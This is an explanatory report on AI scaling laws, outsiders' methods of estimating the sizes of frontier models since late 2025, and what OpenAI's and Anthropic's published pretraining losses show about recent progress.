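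*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that larger models are usually more informative than small ones for fitting a scaling law, although several small ones can be a better use of compute because they average out the noise. It also reports that including checkpoints from the middle of training makes the fit much better. Researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through its run, early enough to stop a bad one. Lourie and colleagues are more cautious about extrapolating a loss, because small errors compound. They would use small experiments mainly to learn which of two designs improves faster with size.

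### The argument that the returns are too small

None of these difficulties is a reason to think that the curve is about to break. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts the curve but objects that the gains are too small for the compute they require. He argues that people treat the regularity of scaling laws as good news even though the laws show that small reductions in loss need enormous increases in compute. Under the 2020 law, in which loss is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

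Under Microsoft's scaling law, no amount of compute could halve MAI-Base-2's total loss, because the result would be below the floor. Lowering the loss by just 5 per cent would take about 14 times the compute. On the same hardware, that means either more than 220,000 chips for 38 days or the original 16,000 for almost a year and a half. At the ladder's fixed ratio, the model would also need about 190 trillion training tokens.

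In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever went further than he had in 2024. He said that the field had spent roughly 2020 to 2025 in an age of scaling and had now returned to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything. Under Microsoft's scaling law, a hundredfold increase removes 56 per cent of the loss above the floor. That figure is consistent with Sutskever's view, which concerns how much the reduction is worth.

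Research and scale are also partly interchangeable. Halving the loss above Microsoft's floor takes about 50 times the compute, and Magic says its recipe needs about 50 times less compute on code than DeepSeek's. A developer would rather find such a recipe than buy 50 times as many chips, but it can't count on finding one. A developer that does find one can still run it on more of the chips it can buy. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, which Bengio and colleagues interpret as a bet that compute will remain important. They thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically.

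### Small gains and long tasks

Ord's argument measures the return in loss. Customers pay for finished work, and a small gain in accuracy can make a large difference to how much work a model can finish. Sinha and colleagues (2025) give this reply in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is p^n. The task length at which the model has even odds is:

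n = ln(0.5) / ln(p), or roughly 0.69 / (1 − p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the tasks it can feasibly complete ten times longer, though its score on a single-step test rises by less than one point. For a customer with a 500-step job, the chance of success rises from under 1 per cent to 61 per cent, which may make a useless product valuable.

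Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the facts they needed for a task, then measured how long they could keep carrying out simple steps correctly. Larger models kept going for longer, even where the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step.

The formula assumes that each step carries the same risk of error whatever happened before, but real errors often are not independent. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes, and that larger size alone did not fix this. In a task that can still succeed after one mistake, the first mistake makes later ones more likely, so the model does worse than its accuracy on fresh steps would suggest.

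Errors can also cluster in one kind of step. A model might complete 99.9 per cent of steps correctly but always fail at the last one, say because it uses the wrong method to install the software it has written. It would never finish a job that ends with that step, however short the job is. When a model retries a task with even odds of success, three attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success if failures are independent, but the extra attempts add nothing if it fails for the same reason each time.

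Checking, by contrast, can raise a model's effective accuracy. A model that makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten of those errors has an effective accuracy of 99.9 per cent, and can manage the 693-step task even if its first attempts don't improve. This works only if the check doesn't miss the error for the same reason the model made it.

The reply also takes the higher accuracy as given, although Ord's objection was to the amount of compute needed to reach it. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy means eliminating nine-tenths of the errors. If the error rate fell only in proportion to the loss above Microsoft's floor, ten times the compute would allow tasks only about 1.5 times longer, and tasks ten times longer would need about 450,000 times the compute. Long tasks can therefore justify the cost of further pretraining only if errors fall considerably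 faster than loss, or if something other than pretraining removes them.

Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla gives a rough check on that assumption. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss above the floor was 19 per cent lower than Gopher's. Chinchilla made 19 per cent fewer errors on MMLU and 23 per cent fewer on BIG-bench, so errors fell roughly in proportion to that loss. But this is only one pair of models from 2022 answering short questions, and the relationship could be quite different for a modern model writing software.

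Researchers have more general evidence that a model's capabilities are tied to its loss. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their size and design differ. Bu and colleagues could also fit smooth laws to scores on some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a sensible ending for a short passage. But earlier work by Lourie and others found that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improved predictably with scale, while performance on others jumped suddenly or got worse before it got better. A developer who can forecast the next model's loss to within a fraction of a per cent may therefore still not know which tasks it will be able to complete.

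## Which frontier models since late 2025 are larger, and how can outsiders tell?

Some recent models are certainly larger than the ones they replaced. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, has 2.4 times as many total parameters as DeepSeek V3, which anyone can check by downloading the files. But Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their leading models. Outsiders try to estimate them from how fast a model generates text, its price, how much memory its servers have and how many obscure facts it can recall. Estimates for a single model can differ by more than a factor of six.

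### Gemini 3 and the speed of output

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, attributed its gains to better pretraining and post-training in a post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). He wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen and that there were "No walls in sight", but he did not say that the model was larger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a mixture of experts that is not a modification of any earlier model. It attributes the improvement partly to changes in architecture but gives no parameter count.

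Commentators reached opposite conclusions about Gemini 3's size. Kellogg concluded that it was "indeed a much larger model", partly because it did very well on a test of factual accuracy on which larger open-weight models tend to score higher. The investor Tunguz (2025) wrote in *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage* that Gemini 3 had one trillion parameters, the same as Gemini 2.5, but gave no source.

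Output speed is one possible clue to a model's size. To produce a token, chips must read the active parameters from memory, and the reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a server reads 20 trillion bytes per second and each parameter takes up one byte (the figures are invented). A model with 100 billion active parameters can then generate at most 200 tokens per second for a single user, and one with 400 billion at most 50.

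A model's speed reveals little about its total parameters. Google sells Gemini 3 Flash as a small, fast model, but TechTalks' *A few interesting observations on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) suggests that it may have a trillion parameters and use only a tiny fraction of them for each token. The article presents this as speculation, but the model's speed doesn't rule it out. Developers can also make a model faster without shrinking it by using newer chips, serving fewer users at once, or having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together.

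### Claude Mythos Preview and its price

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and charged about five times as much per token as it did for Opus, previously its top model. Some commentators took this as evidence that Mythos was about five times larger.

Inferring the size of Mythos from its price relative to Opus assumes that Anthropic earns the same margin on both models and that each parameter costs the same to serve. The table uses invented values to show how the implied size changes with these assumptions, if serving Opus costs Anthropic half of what it charges.

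| Cost of serving Mythos, as a share of its price | Cost per parameter, compared with Opus | Implied size, compared with Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | same | 8 times |
| 50% | same | 5 times |
| 20% | same | 2 times |
| 20% | double | same |

The last two rows are plausible. Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected organisations, so it didn't need a price that would attract a mass market. A model with few users can also cost more per parameter to run, because servers have fewer requests to process together and spread the cost of reading the parameters from memory.

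Even a reliable ratio between Mythos and Opus would not reveal Mythos's size, because Opus's size is also secret. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, has put Opus at about 5 trillion parameters, while others have guessed 3 trillion. If Mythos were five times larger, it would have 25 trillion or 15 trillion parameters, both well above the 10 trillion that commentators often suggest.

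### What fits in memory

The 10 trillion figure is based more on reasoning about hardware. The chips that run a model must hold all its parameters in fast memory, along with working data for every conversation in progress. As a rule of thumb, a model runs efficiently if its parameters fill no more than half the memory in one group of closely connected chips. Each parameter usually takes 8 or 4 bits.

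| Serving hardware | Memory (terabytes) | Parameters in half the memory, 8 bits each | Parameters in half the memory, 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight Nvidia H100s | 0.64 | 320 billion | 640 billion |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 | 3 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 14 | 7 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 20 | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |

The larger systems became widely available only from late 2025, so models have probably grown since then. *What a Model Doesn't Know Tells You How Big It Is* (Jason, 2026) uses memory limits to estimate that the leading Western models have between 2 trillion and 6.4 trillion parameters.

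For an individual model, the method can at best estimate the largest size that would run efficiently. An outsider has to guess which hardware the developer designed the model for and how many bits each parameter takes. The developer may also accept some inefficiency to run a larger model. At 8 bits each, DeepSeek V3's 671 billion parameters don't fit in the memory of an eight-chip H100 server, so DeepSeek spread the model over many servers and accepted the slower connections between them.

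Memory may hardly limit the size of Mythos. Anthropic has access to Google's latest AI chips, and Google can link more than 9,000 of them into a system with about 1,800 terabytes of memory. The estimate of ten trillion parameters is therefore mostly a guess about how much larger Anthropic was willing to make this model than its earlier ones.

### Open-weight models

Outsiders can be certain of a model's size only when its developer releases the parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, according to Jason, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for DeepSeek V3. V4 Pro is therefore 140 per cent larger than V3 but needs only about a third more arithmetic for each token.

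Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, each have about a trillion parameters, like the original Kimi K2 of 2025. Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, also has a trillion, according to The Next Web. That is eight times as many as Mistral Large 2 had in 2024. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 is larger, with 2.8 trillion.

### Spud and the recall of obscure facts

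OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It has not disclosed the size of the underlying base model, code-named Spud. Commentators guessed 6 or 7 trillion parameters based on server memory, and some thought Spud might be about as large as GPT-4.5, or even be GPT-4.5's base model with reinforcement learning added.

The most systematic estimate comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), by Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI, who was not involved in *(Mis)Fitting*. The idea is that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but has to store a fact such as the year a minor museum opened. Earlier research suggests that a model can store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and a founding year that could fall anywhere in five centuries takes about 9 bits.

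Li wrote 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the year an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one real paper, system, employer or co-author. Six "landmark" models of increasing capability define the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if the fourth landmark answers it correctly and the third does not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six get wrong.

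Li then tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a line relating their scores to their size. Each tenfold increase in total parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li could then use the line to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
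| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reasoning) | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

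To measure the error, Li removed each open-weight model in turn, refitted the line and used it to estimate the missing model's size. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72 per cent of the models and within a factor of three for 86 per cent. The 90 per cent range extends by a factor of about 3.2 above and below the estimate. The uncertainty is greater for the largest closed models, because there are hardly any open-weight models above a trillion parameters to fit the line to.

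On Li's line, five extra points double the estimated size. The method is therefore very sensitive to how willing a model is to answer, because it counts a refusal the same as ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of the questions in the fifth tier, whereas the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 per cent. Li attributes the drop in Opus's estimated size between versions 4.6 and 4.8 to more frequent refusals, and treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

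The method also underestimates the size of a large model that rarely saw obscure facts during training, and this error will grow if developers replace web text with generated exercises in reasoning and coding. It also can't estimate the size of Gemini 3 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the sixth landmark, so the way Li sorted the questions inflates its score, and Li left the whole Gemini 3 family out of the estimates.

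### How far to trust the recall test

Li's first version estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two serious problems.

One problem was in the scoring. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed freely could earn a negative score in the harder tiers. Li's code raised those scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. Small models guess more, so they benefited most. This made the line relating size to score too flat, so a slightly higher score implied a much larger model. The other problem was that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, often because several people or places shared a name.

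Correcting both cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC also doubted that number, and took the change as a sign that the method is unstable. Li replied that AI agents had produced the study in about four days, and conceded that it could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li's estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion across twelve combinations of scoring rules and reference models. The table above comes from the revised version, which drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions.

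Even comparisons between two models from the same company, where some of the errors should cancel out, can be unreliable. GPT-5.5 comes out 2.4 times as large as GPT-5 in Li's first version and about 2.3 times in the revised one, but only 1.1 times after Sturb and LawrenceC's corrections. The test therefore gives some support to the view that Spud was a larger model, but doesn't settle the question.

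By Li's central estimates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is about 2.2 times as large as Opus 4.6. The errors on the two estimates are wide enough to allow a ratio of one, or a ratio of five, which is the ratio inferred from the price of Mythos. Anthropic sells the successors to Mythos Preview under the names Mythos and Fable, and it announced Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026 as one underlying model with different safeguards.

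The revised test does pass one informal check. Musk has disclosed that two closed xAI models, Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, have 3 trillion and 500 billion parameters, respectively. Li's estimates of 2.0 trillion and 690 billion are both within a factor of 1.5 of those figures.

Sturb and LawrenceC also found, in every variation they tried, that newer open-weight models recall no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, have risen by about 2 points a month at a fixed model size, so a good score is weak evidence of size. Recall has barely changed, so it can be used to compare the sizes of models released years apart.

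The results are hard to reconcile with Kourabi and Patel's claim that OpenAI built the whole GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base. Without reasoning, GPT-5 scored 75.8 per cent and GPT-4o 65.4 per cent, a gap that corresponds to GPT-5 having about 4.5 times as many parameters. Li also compared the models' mistakes, since two models built on the same base often give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer on 56 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the figure was below 10 per cent, as it was for later steps in the series, which suggests new or heavily altered bases. But each of those comparisons used fewer than 50 questions, and Li calls them suggestive.

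### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch announcement for its next generation, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and does not mention size. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, a third of GPT-4.5's price, but this doesn't imply that it is a third of the size.

OpenAI also sells a fast mode, which runs the same model at up to twice the speed for twice the price. An outsider would think the fast version was twice as large as the standard one if judging by price, but half as large if judging by speed.

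### Grok

Musk is unusual in announcing model sizes. In November 2025 he told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported that xAI planned to launch it early in 2026. In April 2026 he said that xAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5.

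Neither had appeared by 7 December 2026, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Musk said in November that Grok 5 might need another two or three months.

Meanwhile, the models xAI deployed had become smaller. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported in June that Grok 4.5 used a new base of 1.5 trillion parameters, three times the size of the model then handling most of Grok's work on the social network X. But it was half the size of Grok 4, so whether Grok grew in 2026 depends on which earlier model is used for comparison.

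### Omdia's finding that growth had stalled

In spring 2026 the market research firm Omdia concluded that parameter counts in frontier models had risen by only about 5 per cent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021, Cyprus Mail reported. This seems to contradict the talk of larger models. Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell attributed much of the slowdown to agents, which get some of their performance from software tools rather than a larger model.

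The coverage does not list the models Omdia counted, and the growth rate depends heavily on which ones are included. The largest language models of 2019 had around 10 billion parameters, so hundredfold growth would bring the series to about a trillion in 2021. This suggests that Omdia counted the total parameters of sparse models such as Google's Switch Transformer. Size barely changed in the five years from the Switch Transformer to DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it grew by about 24 per cent a year from the Switch Transformer to Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5. From Gopher, the largest dense model DeepMind trained in 2021, to DeepSeek V4 Pro, total parameters rose by 42 per cent a year and active parameters fell by 29 per cent a year.

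A count of published sizes also leaves out the models most likely to have grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that reported parameter counts had stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while frontier laboratories had stopped reporting theirs. Omdia could have included its own estimates for closed models, but those would have the uncertainties described above. Its report came out in the same season as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so it may reflect the period before them.

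Training runs can keep growing while parameter counts stay flat. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about 5 times a year. Omdia's figure is a fair description of the known sizes up to early 2026, but weak evidence about the leading closed models since then.

The table lists the main models roughly in order of release, with total parameters unless it says otherwise.

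| Model | Size | Status of the figure | Larger than its predecessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 1 trillion, or much more | Rumoured; accounts conflict | Unknown |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | About 1 trillion | Disclosed; open weights | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 10 trillion | Rumoured; inferred from hardware and price | Probably, by an unknown factor |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | Disclosed; open weights | Yes, 2.4 times DeepSeek V3 |
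| GPT-5.5 (Spud) | 1.5–15 trillion | Estimated by Li from recall; weak | Probably |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.1–11 trillion | Estimated by Li from recall; weak | Probably larger than Opus 4.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Disclosed by Musk; outsiders cannot check it | Half of Grok 4, but three times the model then in use |
| MAI-Base-2 | 2.8 trillion (80 billion active) | Disclosed by Microsoft | No comparison available |
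| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | No useful evidence from price or speed | Unknown |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | Disclosed; open weights | Yes, 8 times Mistral Large 2 |
| Grok 5 | 6 or 10 trillion | Disclosed by Musk for models in training; unreleased | Yes, if released as described |

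## What do the laboratories' own measurements of pretraining show?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their models' sizes, but late in 2026 both published pretraining losses, which measure the result of pretraining directly. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI released the company's figures, going back to GPT-3.5, on 22 November. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded on 4 December with a curve for Anthropic's models. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025, apart from a dip for GPT-4.5, but fell quickly in 2026. Some critics suspect that OpenAI's method of measuring loss exaggerates the change.

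### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested every base model on the same held-out files from its own codebase. Members of the GPT-4.5 team had explained in 2025 why they preferred this to public benchmarks. According to Weights & Biases' summary of their argument, internet training text often contains benchmark questions or close variants of them, so a good score may reflect memorisation. A company can keep its private code out of the training data much more reliably.

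Cotra and colleagues count 13 models in the data. The chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and also shows an unreleased internal model. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the losses Pachocki stated and the abilities he associates with each. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's post, gives figures for several models in between.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with this level |
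|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning, from which reasoning models developed |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 2.46 | |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
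| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

Pachocki recalls that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026) guesses from the chart's labels that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

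These losses are much lower than those in the Chinchilla paper because code is more predictable than web text. Brackets have to close, and the same variable names repeat often. A loss of 0.76 means the model's average uncertainty is that of a choice between about two equally likely tokens, compared with about seven for Chinchilla on its own test text.

Small differences in loss add up because they apply to every token. The newest model's loss is 0.15 lower than GPT-4's. Over a function of 100 tokens, the difference is 15, so the newer model assigns about 3 million times as much probability as GPT-4 does to the exact code a programmer wrote. Both probabilities are still very small, since programmers can write most functions in many ways.

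Nobody knows the loss floor for this code, a weakness that Pachocki acknowledges. The fall from GPT-4o's loss to 0.76 would have removed 47 per cent of the loss above the floor if the floor were 0.6, but only 24 per cent if it were 0.3.

### Three flat years and a fast fall

Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 over the two years from GPT-4 to o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 the exception. This agrees with the account of Kourabi and Patel, who also claimed that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model. The models' nearly identical losses fit that claim, though different base models could have the same loss by coincidence.

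OpenAI's pretraining may have improved despite the flat line. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o was only about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, yet its loss was no higher. OpenAI seems to have used its better methods to make a cheaper model instead of a stronger one.

The chart also shows that GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.03 lower than GPT-4o's, several times the whole improvement from GPT-4 to o3. OpenAI employees' disappointment in early reviews of GPT-4.5 had contributed to the reports of a "wall", but the extra pretraining had lowered the loss.

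According to Mowshowitz, pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. The first part of the 2026 decline in loss therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached 14 months earlier, though in a model it was willing to sell widely. OpenAI improved on that level after April, when the loss fell from roughly 0.88 to below 0.8. Mowshowitz calls the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 huge and notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model.

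Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-5.5's base model, Spud, as the product of two years of research, according to gw. This suggests that Spud is a new model, despite a rumour that GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5 share a base. The similar losses of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 could be read as support for that rumour.

Pachocki also warns that perplexity does not capture reasoning. The overfeed.news article *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that letting a model reason before it answers does not reduce its perplexity. KIberblick cites a January 2026 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers showed that the model with lower perplexity is not always better.

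### METR's two lines

In an analysis for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures, joined at a break. The best fit put the break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

The factor of seven depends on where the first line starts. Its slope of 0.022 a year averages a sharp fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a long stretch of hardly any change. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so loss fell by at least 0.07 a year between them, three times the average. From GPT-4 to o3 it fell by only about 0.004 a year. The fall since February 2026 is about 40 times as fast as that, although GPT-4's loss is rounded and the true ratio could be anywhere from 25 to 100. Compared with the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the 2026 rate looks like a return to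 an earlier pace, or at most a doubling of it.

The second line is also fitted to only a few models, released over about nine months. Cotra and colleagues plotted models by release date, but the delay between the end of pretraining and release can vary by months. If OpenAI shortened that delay in 2026, loss would appear to fall faster than pretraining actually improved. Cotra and colleagues left the internal model out of the fit, but this did not create the acceleration, since Mowshowitz puts that model's loss below GPT-6.2's.

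Even so, if OpenAI had scaled up the same recipe with compute growing at a constant pace, its curve should have flattened rather than steepened, because under Microsoft's law each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the one before. So compute grew faster, the recipe improved, or both. In gw's view, the timing largely matches what was already public about OpenAI's trouble with pretraining and its recovery.

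Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the rate since February 2026, or in roughly three years at the earlier rate. The faster estimate assumes that a trend based on less than a year of data will continue and that the loss is not close to its floor.

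### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan's post charts Anthropic's loss and OpenAI's side by side. Both fall over time, and Anthropic's also has a flat stretch. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss. Anthropic released them between June 2024 and February 2025, during OpenAI's long plateau, and they improved despite the flat loss.

The three Sonnet models provide weaker evidence of a plateau than OpenAI's figures because they were mid-sized, and the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus was larger. The loss of the models a company sells may not track the loss of its best base model.

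The two charts don't show which company has the better base models, because each company tests on its own code. Code full of standard patterns is easier to predict than experimental research code, so the same model would score differently on the two sets.

The companies may also divide code into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token even for equally good models. Suppose two companies' models each have a total loss of 240 on the same passage of code. One company's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, cuts the passage into 300 tokens, and the other's cuts it into 250. The first company would report a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 0.96.

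According to oaoage, Kaplan holds that outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. Slopes are safer to compare, but they also depend on the tokenizer. If both models in the example improved until the total was 210, the first company would report a fall of 0.10 and the second a fall of 0.12. Dividing a company's recent slope by its own earlier slope, as in METR's factor of seven, cancels this effect if the company kept the same tokenizer throughout.

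A shared test would avoid most of these problems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could fairly easily assemble a dataset for all the leading companies. Results would have to be reported per character or per byte, as Magic does, to remove the effect of tokenizers.

### A change of tokenizer

OpenAI changed tokenizers during the period its chart covers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and o4-mini used o200k, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss*. The o200k vocabulary is about twice as large. Mowshowitz is concerned that the chart may not correct for the switch. Vocabulary size alone can change a model's perplexity, as Lambert points out in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*.

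An uncorrected change of tokenizer would distort the flat part of the curve. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If o200k needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old tokenizer. GPT-4o would then have been clearly better than GPT-4, but the chart would not show the improvement.

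The switch came in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026. For a tokenizer change alone to lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.76, OpenAI would have had to switch again in the opposite direction, to a tokenizer that produces about 19 per cent more tokens from the same code. That would make the model slower and more expensive to run, so OpenAI had little reason to do it.

Larsen and colleagues include odd changes of tokenizer among the ways a company could manipulate its loss. A more extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan also objects that companies can change the loss by how they arrange training or format the test. The methods that Larsen and colleagues describe make a model look worse than it is, which would help a company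 only if it had agreed to a limit on how low its loss could go. OpenAI was under no such limit when it trained these models, so this kind of manipulation is unlikely to explain the fall.

### A small test set

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI concedes that it had only a little held-out code. Toby Ord, a critic of scaling's returns, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

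Random error is unlikely to explain the fall to 0.76. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the test set contains only 100,000 tokens. If the tokens were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 0.006. The real error would be larger because tokens from the same file resemble each other. But every model is tested on the same files, and a difficult sample is difficult for all of them, so much of the error cancels when one model is compared with another. Noise of this size could easily account for the 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3, but the fall to 0.76 is about 70 times larger than that difference.

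Repeated use of a small test set is more troubling. If researchers try many mixtures of training data and keep whichever gives the lowest loss on the same files, they will gradually select mixtures that suit those files in particular, even if the models never see the files in training. Older models could also be at a disadvantage because they were trained before some software libraries existed. A model trained in 2022, for example, would predict code that uses later libraries less accurately. But newer models gain that kind of familiarity gradually, so it is a poor explanation for a sudden break.

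### More code in the training data

Ord also objects that recent models train with more emphasis on code. If OpenAI raised the share of code in its training data around the start of 2026, loss on its codebase would have fallen even if the models were no better at predicting other text. The suspicion is reasonable, since coding has become so important commercially, and Raschka cites choosing the share of code as an example of the unglamorous pretraining work that may still bring gains. Better prediction of code would help programmers, but it would be a narrower improvement than the curve suggests.

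*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) provides the best available evidence on this point. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model on three mixes of text: code, web pages and miscellaneous material. Each mix combined three datasets, all newer than anything the models had trained on, and Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. These precautions also address the problems of differing tokenizers and unfamiliar libraries.

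Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, but this offers limited reassurance because a trillion-parameter model will usually have a lower loss than an 8-billion-parameter one on any kind of text, regardless of how much code it was trained on.

Ivanov's main analysis is more informative. Ivanov predicted each model's capability score from its loss and release date, to find how much newer models gain when loss stays the same. The result hardly depended on which mix of text Ivanov used to measure loss. If newer models had improved much faster on code than on web pages, lower loss on code would have accounted for more of their progress, leaving less for the release date to explain. Among these models, at least, a growing emphasis on code does not seem to have made loss on code diverge much from loss on other text.

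Ivanov's results make Ord's explanation less likely, but they might not hold for OpenAI. The sample didn't include the closed models that produced the 2026 fall, or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on Ivanov's machine. Losses on individual datasets also agreed less closely than losses on the mixes, and OpenAI's test set comes from a single company's codebase. OpenAI could test Ord's explanation directly by publishing the closed models' losses on ordinary prose.

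## How much of the 2026 improvement in pretraining came from scale?

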